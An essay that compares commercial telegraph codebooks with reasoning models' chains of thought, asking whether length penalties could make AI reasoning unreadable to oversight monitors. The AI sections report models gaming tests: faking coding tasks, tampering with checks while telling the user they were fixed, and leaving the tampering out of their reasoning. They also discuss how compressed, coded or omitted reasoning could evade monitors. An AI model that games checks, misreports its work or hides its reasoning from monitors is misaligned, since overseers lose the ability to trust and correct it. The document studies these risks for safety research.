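# Telegraph codebooks and the question of whether length penalties make AI reasoning unreadable

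## Why compare telegrams with a model's reasoning?

Commercial telegraph codes let a business replace a phrase or a whole sentence with one word. Telegraph companies charged by the word, so a firm could cut its bill by sending code words, which its agents looked up in a printed codebook. Anyone without the right codebook saw a string of unrelated words. The first codebook appeared in 1845, and merchants, shippers and travellers used them until transatlantic telephone calls and fast airmail made them obsolete in the 1950s.

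Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. This text costs money to produce, and many developers now train their models with a length penalty, which reduces the reward as the text gets longer. Researchers who want to supervise these models by reading their reasoning worry that the penalty could make it unreadable. Telegraph customers also paid more for longer messages, and much of what they sent became unreadable to outsiders. Their history therefore looks like a guide to what length penalties might do, though how good a guide depends on the details of both cases.

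### What happened to a telegram

A customer wrote the message on a form and handed it to a clerk, who counted the words and took the money. An operator then sent it letter by letter, in Morse code or later on a teleprinter, and the receiving office produced the addressee's copy. In Britain that office folded the telegram into an envelope and gave it to a telegraph boy, according to *The journey of telegrams from senders to recipients, early-mid 20th Century Britain*. The top line of the form, the preamble, recorded where and when the customer handed in the message and its word count.

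Everyone in that chain, except perhaps the boy, could read the message. Nelson Ross retold an old trade joke about this in the 1928 booklet *How to write telegrams properly*. A woman hands in her telegram in an envelope and is indignant when the clerk tears it open, because she doesn't want anyone else to read the telegram.

Telegrams were also expensive. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin gives the transatlantic rate in 1866 as $100 for twenty words in *Compression, Correction, Confidentiality, and Comprehension*, a study based mainly on his own small collection of codebooks. In slides for an earlier talk of the same name, Bellovin (2009) presents codebooks as the solution to both the expense and the exposure.

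Charging by the word also required rules about what counted as a word. *Telegraph Word Counting Examples*, from the New Zealand Gazette of 1910, includes a nine-word French message, with one passage in parentheses, that was counted as ten words. An American customer who wrote "one million" paid for two words, while "1,000,000" counted as seven. A customer who knew the rules could pay less for the same message, and the saving did not depend on how easy the message was to read.

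There were two main ways to send fewer words. One was to drop whatever the recipient could fill in, so that a traveller might wire ARRIVE TUESDAY NOON SEND CAR and trust the family to supply the grammar. The other was to use a codebook, with one copy at each end of the line. Bellovin quotes from the codebook that Charles A. Stoneham & Co., a firm of mining stockbrokers, issued in 1910. A client of the firm might have received this telegram:

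REVERE

In the codebook, "revere" stood for a 31-word sentence, though the word's ordinary meaning gives no hint of the message. The sentence said that the wires had been down, that the client's telegram had arrived too late for any business that day, and that the firm would try to carry out the orders the next day, since they were good for the week.

Codebooks saved more than dropping words did. In *telegraphese 2*, McVey (2002) used several codebooks to encode five telegrams already written in clipped style, and every codebook greatly reduced the word count. Bentley (1906) promised buyers of his codebook, *Bentley's Complete Phrase Code*, a saving of at least 50%.

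### How a reasoning model is trained

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are chunks the size of a word or part of a word. The same word can be split in different ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, a 2026 conference paper on how AI companies bill their customers, gives the example of "Damascus", which could be one token or four ("Da", "ma", "s", "cus"). Customers of cloud AI services pay by the token, so, as with telegrams, a shorter spelling doesn't always cost less. In *the unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer took some abbreviations written by the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 and ran them through a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. "Dog" came out as one token and "Dg" as two.

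A model produces one token at a time, each depending on all the text before it, and can do only a limited amount of computation before producing the next. In *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, Andresen compares the difficulty to multiplying 8,734 by 6,892 in your head. The first step is easy (8,734 times 2 is 17,468), but you have to remember that number while you work out the next one, and you soon lose track. Scratch paper solves this problem, and a model's chain of thought serves the same purpose. Once the model has written 17,468, it can use that number in every later step.

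For long problems this is necessary. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text at some point. They caution, however, that nothing in the design guarantees that a human can understand that text.

Developers improve this working through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that led to right answers. In the simplest version, nobody grades the working. According to Korbak and colleagues, the working stays in recognisable English because the model first learned to write from an enormous quantity of human text.

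If a model solves the same problem once in 2,000 tokens and once in 6,000, a length penalty gives the shorter attempt a higher reward, when otherwise both would get the same. Training then pushes the model toward whatever made that attempt shorter. Developers design these penalties differently. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral AI, describes a mild version that lowers the reward as a response nears a hard limit on length. Developers can also reward readability. The same report describes a small bonus for keeping to one language, added because earlier versions of the model had often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words.

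### Shorter for the developer, readable for the overseer

Every token of reasoning uses computing power and makes the user wait longer. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of ways to reduce both, treats the length penalty as a primary strategy. The blog post *AI's costs are going through the roof* quotes the reporter Joseph Cox of 404 Media on corporate customers who now have their AI tools answer like cavemen to use fewer tokens.

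The people who oversee models want the same text for a different reason, which is to catch misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, want automated monitors to read chains of thought and flag signs of it. This works because models that are about to cheat often write that down, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack". Andresen reports a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues on a model that sometimes faked its coding tasks. The researchers caught about 60% of the most common tricks when they read only the code, and 95% when they also read the reasoning.

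OpenAI has since built a larger set of tests. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict some property of what a model does, such as whether it will act harmfully. This is less demanding than faithfulness, which requires the chain of thought to state what influenced the answer. A monitor can be useful with an incomplete chain of thought, as long as the chain includes the part that reveals the property.

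Length penalties are also the first of several reasons Guan and colleagues give for expecting monitorability to decline over time, because the penalties encourage models to compress their reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a post about the same research, makes the slightly different point that limits on time or tokens give models an incentive to reason less. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a length penalty might lead a model to skip important steps. Andresen expects models to do more of the work internally, before producing each token, and to write less of it out.

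These fears differ somewhat, because a model that compresses its reasoning still writes it all down in some form, whereas a model that skips steps, or does them silently, leaves the monitor nothing to decode. The fear of an actual code appears most fully in *the unintelligibility is ours*, which describes it in order to reject it. In that scenario, the penalty leads models to invent ever denser shorthand, which drifts away from English until nobody can follow it. After reading hundreds of chains of thought, the writer instead believes that the shorthand imitates people's hurried notes.

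Guan and colleagues' results so far give some support to the concern about short reasoning, but little to the idea that reward training itself is making the text worse. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and monitorability did not fall materially across two of OpenAI's large training runs. But the first finding comes mostly from varying how hard models were set to think, not from penalising length during training, and the second comes from only two runs.

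### The inference from telegrams to models

Put together, the telegraph and the length penalty suggest a chain of reasoning with four steps:

1. A price on each unit of language rewards a writer for packing more meaning into each unit.
2. A reader needs a key to unpack the result.
3. Outsiders, including whoever is supposed to be overseeing the writer, do not have the key.
4. Oversight that depends on reading therefore fails.

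Telegrams were charged by the word, and the codebook was the key to reading the coded ones. The outsiders were the clerks and operators who handled the messages and, at times, governments. With models, length is measured in tokens, and the outsider is a human or automatic monitor reading the reasoning. The key to any code in that reasoning, if there is one, would be somewhere in the billions of numbers inside the model that training has adjusted.

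This argument by analogy has no obvious author, though several writers come close to it. Kalaev and Shvets (2026) named a compressed dialect for AI prompts "Telegraph English", but they present it as a useful tool, not a warning. Andresen makes the general case about drifting language at length, but compares it to Old English, which changed so much over a thousand years that modern speakers can't read it, and to Llanito, the mixture of Spanish and English spoken in Gibraltar. Neither work uses commercial codebooks to make an argument about length penalties.

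The analogy depends on the two sides having similar causes, and they differ in an obvious way. A coded telegram had a recipient in another city who needed to recover the meaning exactly, so sender and recipient had to agree on a code beforehand and stick to it. A chain of thought has no recipient except the model writing it. Andresen thinks this makes matters worse, because human languages change slowly so that people can go on understanding each other, and a model's chain of thought is under no such constraint. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) offers the related hypothesis that human language balances ease of production against ease of understanding, while training on mathematics and code rewards right answers and favours density.

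But the lack of a recipient might also make a code less likely. Someone compiled each telegraph codebook, assigning meanings to tens of thousands of words before anyone sent a message. Nobody does this for a model, so a code would have to develop through small changes during training while the model kept getting its answers right. The model might learn an easier way to be brief first.

### Four kinds of unreadable text

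The inference is also vague about its conclusion. "Unreadable" covers at least four outcomes, and they differ in what a baffled reader would need.

*Clipped text* drops words that a competent reader can put back, as in the telegram ARRIVE TUESDAY NOON SEND CAR. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) gives an example from a model's reasoning, "cosine even, sine odd", to illustrate the "telegraphic" style that the model developed when trained to be brief. Anyone who has done some trigonometry can read it. Clipping removes redundancy, the surplus in a message that lets a reader notice and repair mistakes, so the text becomes more vulnerable to errors and slower to read. But readers still don't need a key, because they can fill the gaps from ordinary knowledge of the language and the subject. If a length penalty produces only clipping,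 the inference stops at its second step.

*Text with a public key* is opaque until the reader gets a book that anyone can obtain. In an 1896 travellers' codebook that Bellovin describes, GULLIBLE meant "Baggage seized by the Customs". A clerk could not have guessed that but could have looked it up. Telegraph English is a modern case, with about 40 logical and relational symbols and fixed rules for using them. Guan and colleagues give another example. If a model reasons faithfully in French and the monitor knows no French, that monitor cannot follow the reasoning, although all the necessary information may be there. A monitor that reads French would fix this. In these cases, the second step of the inference holds but the third fails.

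*Text with a private key*, or a private code, carries usable meaning for its writer or intended reader, and an outsider cannot decode it. The key may be an entire codebook that only two people own, or something much smaller. An American code of 1892 for railway workers' organisations, *Sheahan's Telegraphic Cipher Code*, numbered its words and had the correspondents agree on a secret number to add. With a key of 3, someone who wanted to say "struggle", word 5592, would send "production", three places further on. The workers often had to use the railway company's own wires, including during strikes, and a company official with a copy of the book but without the number would have read the wrong word. (Strictly this is a cipher on top of a code. A code replaces words by means of a book, while a cipher changes letters or figures by a rule.)

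A model's reasoning would be in a private code if its tokens had moved so far from their ordinary meanings that people could no longer recover what they meant. Korbak and colleagues call this imaginable, though they think the habits models learn from human text make it less likely. Andresen notes milder shifts in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, where "watchers" apparently means human overseers and "fudge" means sabotage. These words are at most a code that people have already worked out. A private code would also have to help the model reach its answer, so odd words that play no part in that are noise, even if they look sinister.

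*Omission* means that the text leaves out the important matter. One of Guan and colleagues' tests gives a model an impossible coding task, so the model can pass the checks only by tampering with them. In one example, the model tampers with the checks, tells the user that it has made the fix, and writes nothing in its reasoning about having done anything wrong. A monitor could understand every word of that reasoning without learning about the wrongdoing.

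*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, which is how well a reader can follow the reasoning, from coverage, which is whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Clipped or coded text has poor legibility but may have excellent coverage, while text that omits steps can be easy to read but have poor coverage. A length penalty could plausibly cause either problem, since leaving out a step saves at least as many tokens as abbreviating it. The two problems need largely different remedies. A monitor can learn a shorthand or a foreign language, and a codebreaker can sometimes reconstruct a lost codebook from enough messages, but neither can recover a step that the model never wrote down.

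## How did codebooks pack sentences into single words?

People shortened telegrams in many ways, from dropping "a" or "the" to replacing a whole grain offer with ten letters. Generally, the more a method shortened a message, the more the sender and recipient had to agree on beforehand.

### Clipped prose and the Phillips Code

Clipping needed no agreement between sender and receiver. Newspaper correspondents abroad used a version called cablese, leaving out small words and joining others together. In an imaginary exchange in the Los Angeles Times' *New Book Spells Out ‘30’ in Newspeak*, a Tokyo bureau answers an urgent request with ONWORKING, one word instead of the three in "working on it". Copy editors at head office expanded the shortened text, according to McVey's *telegraphic codes and message practice*, an overview of commercial codes.

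Telegraph operators had a shorthand of their own. In 1879 Walter P. Phillips, then at the Associated Press, published a list of abbreviations for sending press reports quickly. The commonest words shrank to a single letter (C for "see", Y for "year"), while rarer words kept more of their spelling, so that "about" became Ab and "ability" became Abty. A few abbreviations covered whole phrases. SCOTUS, for the Supreme Court of the United States, was already in the first edition. Here is a sample sentence:

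ABBG LG WORDS CAN SAVE XB AMTS MON AVOG FAPIB

Everything before FAPIB means "Abbreviating long words can save exorbitant amounts of money, avoiding", and FAPIB stands for "filing a petition in bankruptcy". The abbreviations only reduce the sentence from 15 words to 10, but they reduce it from 87 letters to 36, which mattered more to an operator who had to send every letter. A reader could also guess most of the sentence without the list.

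Phillips described his code as largely a record of what generations of operators already did. *Evans Basic English* (1947), a later code that used the same method, says that competent commercial telegraphers had needed a working knowledge of the Phillips code for more than sixty years. This mild abbreviation developed through use before it was collected in a book, whereas the codes that businesses bought to cut their bills generally had to be written down before anyone could use them.

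### One word for one sentence

Not every codebook reduced the number of words in a message. The first one, Francis O. J. Smith's *Secret Corresponding Vocabulary* of 1845, gave a letter and a number to each of 55,372 entries, according to the *annotated directory of scanned telegraphic codes*. Nearly all the entries were single words, and the only phrases, on the last page, were about sending telegraph messages. In an example from Bellovin, the sender replaced "ciphering" with C.1701. This hid the word from the operator, but the sender still had to transmit one item for every word.

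Codebooks saved words by listing whole phrases, each with a single code word to stand for it. Their compilers had a model in naval signal books, which used a few flags to stand for a whole sentence because a ship's rigging had no room for more.

Clauson-Thue's *The A B C Universal Commercial Electric Telegraphic Code* gave every sentence its own code word. The 1881 printing of the fourth edition had nearly 25,000 sentences. The code words came from several languages, and the first page includes English *abbot*, Spanish *abadesa* and French *abaisser*.

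Clauson-Thue told users to write the message out in full, pick out its leading words, find them in the book and copy the code word beside the matching phrase. In the sample message, the sender reports a better market, asks the price of Dutch crushed sugar, complains about a damaged parcel and adds that a ship called the *Enrique* is stranded. The message takes 87 words in full and 17 in code, including the ship's name. "Keep us well advised of sailings from your port" became *Salissant*.

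That is a ratio of about five to one, but the compiler chose the message. Bentley, who sold codes, warned in his encyclopedia article *Codes* (1925) that it was easy to exaggerate a code's efficiency by inventing a telegram out of its longest phrases. He also thought that long stock sentences often included some detail that didn't fit the case, and that short phrases such as "you had" and "but if" were more useful than rarely used phrases of a dozen words.

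### Gaps, numbers and what the recipient already knew

No compiler could write a separate sentence for every customer and every price, so some phrases had gaps. In the 1896 travellers' codebook that Bellovin describes, GUIDE meant "Is — a responsible customer?", and the next word filled the gap. RICANTI stood for the Bank of Ireland, so GUIDE RICANTI meant "Is the Bank of Ireland a responsible customer?" A book with 1,000 questions like this and 1,000 names would need 2,000 entries and could express a million messages.

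Codebooks listed numbers in separate tables. Bentley's *Complete Phrase Code* of 1906 gave a code word to each whole number up to 1,000, then continued in larger steps. Another table covered sums of money up to £10,000,000.

Some compilers shortened messages further by letting the recipient fill in part of a quantity or price. In the 1936 edition of the ABC Code, JYGUL could mean 41 cases, 41 bales or 41 ounces, and the recipient presumably knew which. John Hinrichs, who compiled codes for grain exporters in Baltimore, had senders give only the last part of a price, and the recipient worked out the rest from the state of the market. A page on a cotton-trade code, *The Standard Telegraphic Cipher Code*, quotes an instruction from his 1890 edition: "the correct tens will easily be supplied when the units are given." An outsider who had the codebook but hadn't been following grain prices would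 not have known what the offer was.

### Several meanings in one word

Hinrichs's 1896 edition, *The Baltimore Export Cable Code*, shows how far a compiler could go by combining tables. In an example from *telegraphic codes and message practice*, the sender takes *addag*, a price of a little over 35 shillings, and *iduce*, a quantity and grade of wheat with a shipping date. Joined together they make *addagiduce*. The recipient splits the word again and reads a complete offer, which breaks down like this (each number counts as one word):

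| Source of the meaning | Plain words | Count |
|---|---|---|
| *addag* | "at sh. 35 / 1/2" | 3 |
| *iduce* | "17,000 Quarters No. 2 Red Winter Wheat"; "ship next month" | 10 |
| neither half on its own | "Firm Offer"; "full cargo per steamer to Cork for orders" | 10 |

One word has replaced 23. (A ship that sailed to Cork "for orders" called there to learn its final port.) Ten of the words in the bottom row belong to neither entry. They presumably came from the table's heading or from instructions that both correspondents had.

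Bentley's encyclopedia article has a made-up example that explains why combining is so powerful. The word is RUCONEJA, and each piece comes from a different table:

- RU opens the set of tables and means "we have sold".
- CO means 500 tons.
- N means shipment in July/August.
- E means Antwerp.
- JA means a price of £1/2/6.

The tables hold 99 quantities, 20 shipping periods, 4 ports and 99 prices, so the compiler has to write 222 entries. But a sender who takes one entry from each table can report 99 × 20 × 4 × 99 = 784,080 different sales. A book on the ABC plan would need a separate code word for each. Because the order is strict, the same syllable can mean a tonnage in one position and a price in another.

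Under the rules of the time, a code word could have at most ten letters, and for most of this period it had to be pronounceable. Bentley counts 100 syllables made of a consonant and a vowel (20 × 5). Five of them fill a ten-letter word, which gives 100⁵, or ten billion, possible words, exactly enough for every ten-figure number. In a figure code, the clerk first wrote the message as a string of figures, with some digits for the sentence, some for the price and so on, and then turned the string into letters. Bentley wrote that the amount such a word could carry "borders on the miraculous" to anyone new to it. The word only had to pick one message from a set that both sides already held, so the message could be any length when written out. But the business had to be routine enough for someone to have drawn up the set.

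For everything less routine, a firm could use a code like Bentley's. It had roughly 30,000 five-letter code words, each for a single word or a short phrase, and the sender could join any two of them into one ten-letter word. Here are four from Bentley's article:

- UGVAY: "Referring to your telegram of the 31st"
- AHHEM: "do not agree"
- OGYOZ: "prefer to"
- BISIJ: "resume buying"

The sender wrote UGVAYAHHEM OGYOZBISIJ and paid for two words instead of 14. Each ten-letter word joined two five-letter code words, which would have cost twice as much to send separately. The recipient split each word in half and looked up the halves. Pairing 30,000 code words this way gives 30,000 × 30,000, or 900 million, possibilities, which is probably what the title page meant by "nearly 1000 million combinations".

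Bentley could promise a saving of at least half because the book also listed ordinary commercial vocabulary one word at a time, and each plain word took up only half of a ten-letter code word. Even a message that matched none of the book's phrases therefore shrank by half. Bentley's preface demonstrates this on an already heavily shortened telegram, beginning "Agreement hopeless, conditions imposed prohibitive", which goes from ten words to five. The preface also encourages users to fill a leftover half-word with the start of the next message, and one example covers three subjects in two words.

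### A smaller bill rather than fewer letters

Counting both words and letters in these examples shows what the compilers were trying to save.

| Message | Words: plain → coded | Letters and figures: plain → coded |
|---|---|---|
| ABBG LG WORDS ... (Phillips Code) | 15 → 10 | 87 → 36 |
| The sugar and *Enrique* message (ABC Code) | 87 → 17 | 424 → 144 |
| UGVAYAHHEM OGYOZBISIJ | 14 → 2 | 62 → 20 |
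| *addagiduce* | 23 → 1 | 94 → 10 |
| *ababdkojyx* | 2 → 1 | 7 → 10 |

The Phillips sentence is the only one in which the letter count fell by a larger factor than the word count. In all the codes for paying customers, the word count fell by a larger factor, and in the last row the letter count rose. That row comes from a newspaper paragraph that Bentley coded word for word. It begins "A mutual understanding", with *ababd* for "a" and *kojyx* for "mutual". Coding those two words turned seven letters into ten but halved the price. Coding "the" as *ukmyh* also makes sense only as a way to lower the price.

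Bellovin writes that compilers came to measure compression in money rather than characters. They had no reason to care how long a code word was if it stayed under the letter limit, and they had some reason to prefer long words, because the spare letters helped recipients notice errors.

The most elaborate systems could take three separate processes to code one message. Bentley thought they were uneconomical once a firm counted the delay and the salaries of the clerks at both ends as well as the telegraph bill.

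### What the clerks did

To encode a message, the sender started with a rough idea of what it had to cover, used an index to find the right section of the codebook, and searched it for the closest phrase. The final wording therefore depended on which phrases the book contained. Decoding was much easier because the code words were listed alphabetically and the clerk only had to look each one up. In a 1900 newspaper article that McVey reprints in *resources*, a professional compiler called decoding "mere child's play" and said that sending was the difficult part. Even so, an office-equipment magazine complained in 1921 that firms too often left the coding to a stenographer or clerk.

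In Harmsworth's Business Encyclopedia's *Cables and Cabling* (1925), Charles W. R. Hooker follows an outgoing message through the cable department of a large firm. It goes roughly like this:

1. A partner writes the message on a numbered sheet and keeps a carbon copy. The department checks the number, in case a sheet has gone missing, and logs the time.
2. A clerk writes the code words down the left side of a page and their meanings down the right. Carbon paper lies under the left half only, so the copy shows the code words without the meanings.
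3. A second clerk decodes that copy from scratch. The first clerk reads one version aloud while the second compares it with the other, since only the listener can notice a mistake.
4. Someone types the coded message on the telegraph company's form. In some firms a third person, who has had nothing to do with the coding, then checks the address.
5. A messenger takes the form to the company's office, along with a book that records the date, the time and the number of words.

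When a message arrived, a clerk checked its word count against the number given at the top, decoded it and rushed a copy marked "unchecked" to the manager concerned. A second clerk then decoded it again. Nobody could tell which coded cables in a pile were urgent, so Hooker suggested starting the important ones with the code word WHIZZ. If a market was about to close and there was no time for any of this, the firm sent the message in plain language and paid the extra.

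### One-part and two-part books

Clerks had to look things up in both directions, by meaning to send and by code word to receive. The cheapest way to allow for both was to put phrases and code words in the same alphabetical order, so that a single list served for everything. This is called a one-part book. The ABC Code is one, and its first page begins like this:

| Code word | Meaning |
|---|---|
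| *Aaronical* | Abandon |
| *Abacist* | You must abandon |
| *Abacot* | Do not abandon |

However, a code word's position in the alphabet reveals roughly where its meaning falls in the alphabet. The sample message about sugar and the *Enrique* has 16 code words apart from the ship's name, and 15 of them begin with the same letter as the leading word of the phrase they replace. The market became *Maundering*, the weather *Waxwork*, the survey *Sweeten* and the tugs *Turtle*. The exception is *Enemistar*, for Dutch crushed sugar, which seems to come from the book's separate list of commodities. An outsider who knew that *Streamlet* meant "stranded" and *Turtle* meant "tugs" could infer that every code word between those two had a meaning alphabetically between "stranded" and "tugs", and each correct guess would make the next one easier.

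Anyone could buy the ABC Code for 15 shillings and use it to read messages written in the code. For people who wanted secrecy, Clauson-Thue offered a cipher. Each sentence in the book had a five-figure number, and two correspondents could agree on a key of ten different letters, such as CUMBERLAND, to stand for the digits 1 to 9 and then 0. The code word *maundering* stood for sentence 08561, so with that key the sender would write DAERC instead.

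In a two-part book, the order of the code words is unrelated to the order of the meanings, so an outsider who learns one entry can't infer its neighbours. The sender uses a list sorted by meaning, and the recipient uses another sorted by code word. Bellovin calls this the normal design for codes that were seriously meant to be secret. A two-part book takes more work to produce because the compiler has to scramble the pairs and print everything twice.

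J. G. Bloomer's 1874 codebook was a one-part book with blank columns that customers filled in themselves to disguise sentences. To disguise sentence 2175, "Buy at seller's option", a clerk picked another code word at random, such as number 2228, *Doctor*, and wrote 2228 beside the sentence and 2175 beside *Doctor*. The clerk then telegraphed *Doctor*, and the recipient looked it up, found 2175 and turned to that sentence. Both firms had to write the same numbers in their copies, one pair at a time. Bellovin assumes that very few did so to any noticeable extent.

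Most commercial users seem to have cared more about economy than secrecy, which *telegraphic codes and message practice* calls ordinarily a secondary aim. A compiler who only wanted to save money had no reason to scramble the code words, since *Turtle* cost the same to send whatever it stood for, and clerks could find it faster in an ordered list. Saving money therefore explains the code words, but not the extra trouble that made some codes hard to break.

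### Phrases written in advance

Compilers chose phrases they expected customers to need, so they tended to write codebooks for one trade at a time. There were codes for the butter trade, dentists' suppliers, fireworks makers and dealers in ostrich feathers. In 1868, Francis Bolton, a British army captain, instead tried to foresee nearly everything that anyone might want to say. The surviving copy of his codebook stops at "Leeward" and includes 257 phrases with the word "home", such as "Home late of a night".

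Bentley recommended that anyone compiling a firm's own code read through its cables from the past year or two, look for recurring phrases, and concentrate on those that the existing code handled badly. Some firms marked each phrase in their codebook whenever they used it, which showed the next compiler which phrases were worth keeping. In the 1890s a London code maker named Payne took a percentage of what the new code saved.

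The White Star Line's code, which another compiler praised in 1900, came closer to developing through everyday use. J. Bruce Ismay, the son of the company's head, began it as a young man in the New York office, with code words for sailing dates and the rooms that passengers wanted. He added to it day by day, but each new code word was useless until the office at the other end had it too.

This made it awkward to revise a code. *The Robinson Telegraphic Cipher* needed fifteen more pages in 1897 because the grain trade had new grades, railroads and ways of doing business. Robinson left every old code word unchanged and printed the new ones in italics, so that customers would use those only with correspondents who owned the revised edition. Bentley avoided new editions because customers disliked the expense and confusion. Instead, his book included more than 2,000 code words without meanings,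 which each firm could assign to its own ships, customers and goods. A firm that wrote in "Peter Robinson" could send "Request Peter Robinson" as a single word.

Prewritten phrases could also remind senders what to include. The *BEAMA Code* of 1922, for engineers, took the sender through a fixed series of items in each section, and its compilers claimed that this often forced an otherwise careful engineer to check for missing data. An outsider could not have read a message in that code, but it would probably have been more complete than one the same engineer wrote in plain English.

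But anyone with something unexpected to say had to choose the nearest available phrase or do without the code. Naval flag signals already had this limitation. Nelson wanted to signal that England "confides" that every man will do his duty, but settled for "expects" because only that word was in the signal book. Hitt (1916) wrote in *Manual for the Solution of Military Ciphers*, a US Army textbook, that the need for exact expression "practically excludes the use of codes for military work", except perhaps for a special code for tactical orders.

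Bentley's book could handle unexpected messages better than most codebooks because it listed so many single words. To prove this, the preface encodes the opening of the King's Speech to Parliament of 1906. The speech begins with the death of the King of Denmark, and the clerk would have had to send "lamented", "affection", "sorrow" and "bereavement" in plain English. A note explains that these words, "being uncommercial", are not in the code.

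## Did the price per word cause the codes?

Compilers sold codebooks as a way to cut the telegraph bill, and people did code most on the routes where words cost most. If the bill was the reason codes existed, people should also have stopped coding when words became cheap. But the price of an Atlantic telegram fell by 95%, and firms went on buying codebooks for another half century.

### What a word cost

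When the Atlantic cable opened in 1866, sending twenty words to London cost £20, or $100. Scientific American's *Cost to Message London Is “Exorbitant”* reports that the magazine's editors sent a message of exactly twenty words that August. The company charged them £24 because it billed for the date as well.

At these rates, according to PBS, the cable carried 2,772 commercial messages in three months of 1867, or about thirty a day, which was 5% of its capacity. When the company halved the rate, its daily revenue rose from $2,500 to $2,800, so traffic must have more than doubled.

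Accounts of the new rate differ. PBS gives it as $46.80 for ten words, which would have halved the minimum charge but barely changed the price per word. Chest of Books' *Miscellaneous Information Pertaining To Submarine Telegraph* gives $50 for twenty words. This second rate fits better with Bentley's memory of early rates as high as 10 shillings a word, or about $2.50.

A French company opened a competing route in 1869, and rates began to fall. Chest of Books lists later prices of $1 a word and then 25 cents, both without a minimum. It gives no dates for these prices, but it reports 16 cables laid across the North Atlantic. There were 15 by 1900, so the 25-cent rate was probably in force around then.

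Telegrams within one country were much cheaper. The British rates below come from GBPS's *Inland Telegram Rates 1870-1982* and the New Zealand ones from NZETC's *Telegraph Charges*.

| Route | Date | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | 1866 | $100 for up to 20 words |
| Atlantic | about 1900 | 25 cents (1s) a word |
| New Zealand, inland | 1869 | 2s 6d for 10 words, then 6d for every 5 |
| New Zealand, inland | 1870 | 1s for 10 words, then 6d for every 5 |
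| New Zealand, inland | 1873 | 1d for each word after the first 10 |
| Britain, inland | 1870 | 1s for 20 words, then 3d for every 5 |
| Britain, inland | 1885 | 6d for 12 words |

Even at 25 cents, a word across the Atlantic cost about 24 times as much as a word inside Britain.

### How many telegrams were in code

Figures for coded traffic are few and far apart. In 1854, one eighth of the telegrams between New York and New Orleans were in code. This was twelve years before the Atlantic cable, so ocean rates cannot have been the cause. New Orleans was a cotton port, and the *annotated directory of scanned telegraphic codes* lists an 1846 cotton code titled *Condensing Correspondent*. Merchants therefore probably coded some of those messages to shorten them. But by then people could also buy codes designed mainly for secrecy, and the figure doesn't separate messages coded for brevity from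 those coded for secrecy.

*Telegraphic codes and message practice* quotes an 1894 writer in Chambers's Journal who called the code an "essential" adjunct to the foreign correspondence of every business house. The best figure for the 1920s comes from William Friedman, a cryptologist who advised the American delegation at an international telegraph conference in 1928. In an article reprinted in the War Department's *Articles on Cryptography and Cryptanalysis* (1942), he estimated that business firms, which used code, accounted for about 88% of overseas traffic, and private individuals, who used plain language, for 12%.

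The 88% comes from a breakdown by customer, not a count of coded telegrams. Firms sometimes sent plain messages, especially when they were in a hurry, so the coded share was presumably somewhat lower. It was still far higher than the one eighth of 1854, although a busy domestic line and the world's ocean cables are not really comparable.

### Who coded and who didn't

Merchants had the most to gain from codes because they sent similar messages again and again to the same few correspondents. Bentley wrote that some firms spent £30,000 a year on cables. For them the price of a codebook was trivial. Most big offices kept three or four of the best-known public codes, since a code became more useful as more correspondents owned it.

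Some firms also paid for codes of their own. The Saturday Evening Post's *Lost Your Money?* (1948), a profile of the American compiler William J. Mitchel, describes one he made for a silk importer. It had 400,000 code words, took two years and nine assistants to compile, and cost $100,000.

Bankers and brokers were early customers too. *telegraphic codes and message practice* describes a code that J. S. Buell published in Buffalo in 1860 for bankers, stockbrokers, insurers, commission merchants and private individuals. But a bank had more reason than a grain dealer to worry about who read its telegrams. In 1882 Frank Miller, a Californian banker, published a code that, according to Bellovin, contained the first one-time pad. The sender added an irregular number from a list to each code number, then crossed the irregular number off and never used it again. The book saved little money because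 it did little to shorten messages.

Newspapers paid high rates for long dispatches, but they mostly shortened their sentences instead of using codes. In 1870 Horace Greeley, the editor of the New York Tribune, spent $5,000 to transmit one report on the Franco-Prussian War. The high price gave newspapers a reason to be brief, but news reports did not repeat the same phrases often enough for phrase codes to be much use.

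Most private individuals kept to plain language or dropped a few words. Compilers tried to interest them in codes. The *directory of code scans and transcriptions* lists a *Social Code* that had reached its second edition by 1874, and the phrase book *Unicode*, in print by 1886, had the code word COGNOSCO for "Dining out this evening, send my dress clothes here". But someone who sent a few telegrams a year, often to people who did not own the same codebook, would have had little use for one. The GBPS rates also include a reduced fee for telegrams that the office could hold overnight, which gave British customers who could wait a simpler way to save money.

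Governments used codes both to save money and to keep secrets. John Bigelow, the American consul-general and later minister in Paris in the 1860s, urged Secretary of State William Seward to adopt a new cipher because French officials saw every telegram, according to *Seward's Other Folly*. The State Department issued new codes in 1876 and 1899, both covered in the Department of Defense's *United States Cryptologic History*. But Bellovin writes that the State Department cared much more about saving money than about secrecy, and that its diplomats habitually mixed code words with plain ones.

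The American armed forces made similar compromises. In 1899 the army issued a supplement to a commercial code, mainly to save money, but told officers to use it for confidential messages as well. That year the navy ordered its officers to encode only the confidential part of a message, because operators made mistakes with strange words. Officers could encode the rest if doing so would make the telegram significantly cheaper.

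### Codes for people who wanted secrecy

Secrecy could be reason enough to write a codebook, even without the tariff. The first codebook, the *Secret Corresponding Vocabulary* of 1845, is an example. In its preface, Francis O. J. Smith, Samuel Morse's business partner, acknowledged that using fewer signs would make messages cheaper, but he called secrecy "far the most important consideration" (quoted in Bellovin).

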